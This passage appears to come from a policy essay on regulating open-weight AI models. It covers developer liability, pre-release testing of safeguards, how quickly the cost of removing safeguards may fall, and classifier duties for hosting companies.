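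Ball argues that developers of open-weight models would become liable almost automatically, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers can always take stronger precautions. An open-weight developer might therefore look careless in court whatever precautions it had taken. He suggests that these models could have their own certifier, with different standards.

Those standards would have to apply mainly before release and include a large margin for later attacks. Ball expects any given AI capability to become roughly ten times cheaper within a year. If the cost of removing safeguards fell at the same rate, an attack that cost $1 million at release would cost about $260,000 seven months later and $10,000 after two years. Safeguard removal may not follow that trend, but a test based only on the cost at release would be far too lenient.

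The EU Code's examples of safeguards include initially keeping a model's weights private. A developer could offer the model on its own servers for a year and give the weights only to vetted testers, who would try to remove the safeguards. If they found an attack that took few resources, the developer could still withhold the weights from the public. A strict rule requiring an initial private period would delay or prevent some useful releases, including releases to researchers who need the weights to study or adapt the models.

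After a model's weights are published, regulators would still have some influence over the companies that run the model for other people. They could require these hosts to use classifiers and to repair them by the same deadlines that apply to developers.
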